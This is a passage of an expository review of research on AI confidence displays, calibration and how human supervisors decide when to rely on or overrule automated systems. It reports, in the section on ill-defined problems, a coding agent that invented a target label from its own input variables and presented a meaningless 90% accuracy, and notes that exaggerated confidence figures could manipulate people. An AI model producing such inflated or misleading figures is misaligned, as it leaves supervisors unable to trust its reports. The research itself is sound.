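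If the supervisor loses 1 point for each check and 5 for each unattended fault, the single alarm isn't worth checking. With the graded alarm, the supervisor can check only the warnings, which loses 115 points and saves 350. A single alarm with a stricter limit would do equally well as long as these penalties stay the same. But if the penalty for an unattended fault rose to 100 points, the cautions would be worth checking too, and the stricter alarm wouldn't report them.

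The machine can also ask for help when its confidence is low. Warmsley and colleagues had 16 people work with an image classifier that was right 80% of the time. They compared its ordinary output probabilities with a separate program trained to predict whether each answer was correct. In the first round, with eight people and 50 images per session, the separate program reduced the average number of uncorrected errors from 4.75 to 2.37 and unnecessary interventions from 9.37 to 4.1. Team accuracy rose from 90% to 95%. The classifier was no more accurate, so the gain came from better selection of the images on which to ask for help.

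All 16 participants worked at the laboratory that ran the study, and they looked at every image, whereas a supervisor of several machines usually has other work. In the first round, the program lowered its limit whenever a person ignored a request for help, which made further requests less likely. This could be dangerous outside the laboratory, because a supervisor too busy to answer would receive fewer requests, even if the earlier ones had been justified.

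### Attention, fatigue and delay

Continuous displays take up attention even when nothing is wrong. A supervisor of 12 vehicles who looks at each one's confidence display for two seconds a minute spends 24 seconds of every minute on them. Taylor found that some pilots who tested a display for an autonomous fighter aircraft wanted the display to show who had the advantage only when their own aircraft was on the defensive.

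Interruptions take less attention overall, but people start to ignore alarms when too many are false. Supervisors may use the same display for years, so short experiments can't measure how quickly they would start to ignore confidence cues. Jansen, Colley and colleagues ran a longer study of displays of an automated vehicle's uncertainty, but even their 50 participants watched driving videos twice a day for only three days.

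Designers can make a display steadier by smoothing its figures. The software in Taylor's project reassessed the situation several times a second, too fast for pilots to follow. But smoothing also delays the display of a sudden drop in confidence. If a display shows the average confidence over the past 30 seconds, and the true figure suddenly drops from 90% to 30%, the displayed figure takes 20 seconds to reach 50%. The drivers in the heartbeat experiment had only seven seconds between the takeover request and a collision.

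A display could smooth gradual changes and still show sudden ones immediately. The robot's interface offers a way to do this because it shows the result of the quick model check beside the slower forecast. The check can show within a second that the robot's position no longer fits the old forecast, but the supervisor then has to decide whether to intervene, with no new success probability yet available.

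## When a confidence figure improves decisions and when it misleads

A display can make people slower, more cautious or more trusting without improving the results. The value of a confidence report is how much it improves the results a supervisor can expect, compared with having no report. Measuring this requires a comparison group that sees no report and, ideally, another that sees random reports like those in the robot-driving experiment.

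### What an honest figure adds

Suppose an AI handles two equally common kinds of case. It is right in 95% of the first kind and 65% of the second, while a person working alone is right in 70% of both. The person can't tell the two kinds apart, so the AI's confidence figure is their only guide. The table shows what happens if they rely on the AI whenever its figure is above 70%.

| Figures shown for the two kinds of case | What the person does | Correct results | Value of the report |
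|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always relies on the AI | 80% | – |
| 95% and 65% | Takes over the second kind | 82.5% | +2.5 points |
| 95% and 85% | Always relies on the AI | 80% | 0 |
| 65% and 45% | Takes over every case | 70% | −10 points |

The overconfident figure in the third row removes the gain but does no further harm, because this person would have relied on the AI anyway. The underconfident figures in the last row are worse than no figure.

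With a weaker AI, overconfidence is the greater danger. If the AI were right in 75% of the first kind and 45% of the second, it would average 60%, and a person without a confidence figure should do all the work alone, getting 70% right. Accurate figures would raise that to 72.5%, because the person would hand over only the first kind. A figure of 85% for both kinds would lower it to 60%, because the person would hand over everything.

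These calculations assume that the person is equally good at both kinds of case. Suppose instead that they are right in 80% of the first kind and 60% of the second, which still averages 70%. With the original AI and its accurate confidence figures, taking over the second kind now gives correct results in 77.5% of cases, less than the 80% from always relying on the AI. The person should compare the AI's figure with their own accuracy on the same kind of case, but few people know that accuracy.

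### Reliance that changes without better results

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 people, participants made their own prediction, saw information about the AI's prediction, and chose which of the two to submit. They gained 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half the participants saw a well-calibrated confidence figure, stated as the number of times out of ten that the AI is right about similar people.

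Participants who saw the confidence figure chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others chose it about equally often at every confidence level. The figure had the same effect on participants who had to decide without seeing the AI's answer whether to hand over a case, much as a supervisor does before dispatching a truck. But it did not significantly change the accuracy of the final answers.

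The AI was right in 75% of cases and the participants in 65%, and the same cases were difficult for both. Participants were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, even the lowest. When the AI's confidence was high, they usually agreed with it already, so it could correct few of their answers.

The experiment was also small, with 36 people in each group. Even if we treat every answer as independent, it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a 2.5-point gain. It is therefore weak evidence that the confidence figure had no value, but it does show that people's reliance on a system can closely follow its stated confidence without a large improvement in their results.

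Zhang and colleagues expected people to do better if they had information the AI lacked. They therefore gave half the participants a model that ignored marital status, the most informative attribute, and told them so. Knowing marital status helped these participants little, because the model was almost as accurate without it, at 83% in tests compared with 84% for the full model.

A supervisor's extra knowledge helps most when it reveals errors the AI would otherwise make. Suppose notices of road closures would reveal 15 of the 35 errors the AI makes in every 100 cases of the second kind. A supervisor who follows the AI except when a notice contradicts it would get 80% of those cases right, and 87.5% overall if accuracy on the first kind stays at 95%. The confidence figure shows when the notices are worth looking up. Even if checking every case would give the same results, the figure is still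 useful because it halves the number of checks.

### Figures that are too high or too low

People often fail to notice when an AI's average confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People were right about 65% of the time without help. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photos without feedback, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem.

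In a second experiment, another 126 people read beforehand whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also saw the correct answers during practice. In both experiments, participants then judged 30 more photos without feedback.

| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no warning | Accuracy gain, no warning | Advice adopted, with warning and feedback | Accuracy gain, with warning and feedback |
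|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

When the AI's confidence figures were off by an average of 10 points in either direction, people lost about two fifths of the benefit of its help, measured as the difference between their first and final answers. Every group in the experiments saw confidence figures, so the results don't show whether a wrong figure is worse than none.

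With the warning and feedback, about three quarters of participants recognised a wrong confidence figure, but their results hardly improved. Those with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often. The example in the warning may have contributed to this. It described an AI that claimed 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the actual gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a figure of 80% would have rated the AI below their own unaided accuracy.

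That can't explain why people who knew their AI was underconfident still adopted its advice only 45% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that people who distrusted the confidence figure came to distrust the answers too. In both groups with a wrong figure, people who received the warning and feedback rated the AI's predictions as less accurate, although the predictions were right exactly as often as before. A warning would probably help more if it gave the corrected figure, as in "when this system shows 80% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time".

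An AI's stated confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. In a randomised experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence and could stay there after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced this effect. Suppose a supervisor who is right 70% of the time works for months with an AI that usually states 95% confidence, and comes to feel 85% sure of their own judgement. If the AI then accurately reports 80%, the supervisor will overrule it when they should not.

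### Calibrated figures that conflict with a person's own judgement

A supervisor can have useful knowledge and a perfectly calibrated confidence figure and still be unable to combine them well. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person who would act at given levels of their own confidence and the machine's would also act if both were higher. They prove that in some situations every rule of this kind falls short of the best possible decisions, even when the machine's figure is perfectly calibrated and people succeed more often when they feel more confident.

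Suppose a truck's system reports higher confidence when its camera shows a clear road, and its supervisor is more confident when the traffic map shows an empty one. The table gives invented chances of success for the four combinations, which are equally common.

| | Supervisor doubtful (heavy traffic) | Supervisor confident (no traffic) |
|---|---|---|
| System states 50% (view partly blocked) | 10% | 90% |
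| System states 60% (clear road) | 90% | 30% |

The system is perfectly calibrated, because trips rated 50% succeed half the time and trips rated 60% succeed 60% of the time. The supervisor's confidence is also informative, since trips succeed 60% of the time when the supervisor is confident and 50% when the supervisor is doubtful. But trips succeed only 30% of the time when the system rates them 60% and the supervisor is confident, because a road that is both clear and empty may be closed.

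If a successful trip gains 1 point, a failed one loses 1 and staying in the depot loses 0.25, the truck should go only in the two cases with a 90% chance of success. To follow this policy, the supervisor would have to send it when one sign is good but hold it back when both are, which few people would think to do. Under the assumption about rational behaviour, the best they can do is send it in all but the worst case. This earns about 0.24 points per trip, compared with 0.28 for the best policy.

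Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a confidence figure human-aligned if the chance of success never falls when the machine's confidence and the person's both rise or stay the same. One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the figure separately for each level of the person's confidence. The supervisor would state their confidence first, and the system would then report 10%, 90%, 90% or 30%. According to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), perfect alignment also makes learning the best decision rule more efficient.

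Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the theory in a card game with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated for three groups, but the researchers varied which cards people saw, and so how well the AI's confidence fitted with their own.

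In the group with the poorest fit, a red card could be up to 20 percentage points less likely when both the person and the AI were more confident in red. The largest such reversals in the other two groups were 6 and 10 points. People in these two groups also corrected a first guess that was not the best available more often than people in the poorest-fit group, by at least 15 points.

Because the groups saw different selections of cards, alignment may not explain the whole difference. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw the same selections as the group with the poorest fit, but with figures that the researchers had recalibrated using data from 302 other players. Recalibration reduced the largest reversal from 20 points to 12, and people made the best guess about 2 points more often. The theory shows that misalignment can do harm, but this small gain might not justify asking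 supervisors for their own confidence before every decision.

### Expert teams with two AI advisers

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents. For one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers with confidence figures and explanations, and gave a final answer. The question writers had aimed for questions on which people and AI systems had different strengths, unlike the income cases, which were difficult for both. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and a randomly chosen agent's answers 59% of the time, but the teams' final answers were right 82% of the time.

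The confidence figures seem to have contributed little to this gain, since they only weakly predicted whether teams would switch answers. One of the researchers watched recordings of the teams and attributed about 55% of the revisions to agreement between the two agents, about a third to the players' own knowledge, 4% to explanations, and about 2% to confidence. Teams that relied on confidence were right only slightly more than half the time, but this happened only a dozen or so times, too few for a reliable estimate.

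Two agents' confidence figures can be hard to compare even if each agent's figures are a useful guide to its own answers. On one question, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team correctly chose nitrogen, which it had already guessed and which the second agent had explained clearly.

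Explanations that cited specific clues from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. However, players were also drawn to explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, which were weak signs of a correct answer. Coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question were better signs. A designer who asks an agent for evidence should therefore make it easy to check whether the evidence supports the answer.

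Agreement could also mislead teams. In 20 of the 31 cases where one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, the team kept the wrong answer. Two agents built on similar models can make the same mistake, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears.

The study observed people's choices without randomly assigning confidence figures or explanations, so other differences between the agents or questions could explain the results. The agents also used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and better-calibrated models might make confidence figures more useful.

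### When nobody has settled what success means

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to making well-calibrated trust the general goal of decision support. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI correctly identifies the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter there, slips on wet ground and injures their head. The accuracy of the AI's answer doesn't settle whether the hiker made a good decision.

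Benk and Sokol distinguish between small-world problems, where people know the options and possible outcomes, and large-world problems, where even the goals may be unclear. Trusting the AI is only one strategy open to a hiker in fog, who could also wait for it to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. Measuring whether trust is well calibrated requires a correct answer to check against, which large-world problems may not have. People's goals can also change while they work with the AI.

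The best reply is that describing the decision better solves much of the problem. The AI reported which path was shorter, but the hiker needed to know the chance of getting down safely. The hiker could also wait or turn back, each with its own expected payoff, and a report is valuable if it helps people choose among these options. The decision-theoretic framework of Guo and colleagues can account for all this, but Benk and Sokol answer that it works only after people have settled the options and goals, which is often the hardest part.

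They accept calibrated trust as a goal for well-defined problems, so the disagreement is partly about how common such problems are. Sending a truck to meet a deadline is fairly well defined, but many jobs for software agents are not. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use a coding agent to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left. Without guidance, the agent invented a substitute for this information from the same variables it then used to make predictions, so the resulting accuracy of about 90% was meaningless.

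Eleven of the 20 finished projects contained this flaw. Recalibrating the accuracy figure would not have fixed it, because the figure did not measure what the company wanted to know. Experts questioned the assumptions more often but completed less of the task in the 30 minutes available. People who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. The study was small and exploratory, but it illustrates why a supervisor should check what a success probability refers to before using it.

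### Comparing the remedies

Recalibrating the figure has the best experimental support. In the photo experiments, people were randomly assigned to different average confidence levels, and those with the accurate average gained about 5 points more than the others. Developers can often recalibrate a system from past results without requiring anything of the supervisor. For the coding agents discussed earlier, recalibration nearly eliminated the average overestimate but did not help separate good patches from bad ones. It also can't help much if the supervisor is no better than the machine at the cases that are difficult for the machine.

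However, in an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, cited by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, people sometimes decided better with deliberately uncalibrated confidence figures. Exaggerated figures could help if people react too weakly to calibrated ones, but Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same technique to manipulate people into harmful choices. Exaggerated figures would also mislead a supervisor who applies the threshold rule, especially when failures have serious consequences.

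Another remedy is to replace the system's stated confidence with its measured reliability on similar work. In the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, this helped people about as much as the model's confidence did. Quiz teams also used agents' track records. On questions where an agent could answer without approval, a team could silence it for the rest of the game, and the agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether the team did so. One team silenced an agent that had answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points by silencing agents than they would have by leaving them active.

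Measured reliability is harder to exaggerate, but someone has to collect results for each system and kind of work. A high score on a general test is a poor substitute for those results, because Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in agents' capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

The evidence for training with feedback is mixed. In the photo experiments, a warning and ten practice tasks with feedback helped people recognise a wrong figure but didn't improve their results. Training people to judge their own accuracy may be more useful. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports that calibrating people's self-confidence improved their performance when working with an AI. Longer practice might help too. When the two agents disagreed, quiz teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament, though the lack of a comparison group makes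 it hard to know how much of this came from feedback.

These experiments provide less evidence about asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer than about any other remedy. The income, photo, card and quiz studies all asked for people's own answers first, so they can't show what difference the order makes. The main argument for asking first is that the system can record people's judgement before its own figure influences them, as multicalibration requires. But people may become attached to their first answer, especially if another adviser repeats it.

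Deciding first also takes time, so it suits a supervisor who is approving a plan or reviewing finished work. A driver with seven seconds to avoid a collision can't write down an independent judgement and then compare it with the car's output.
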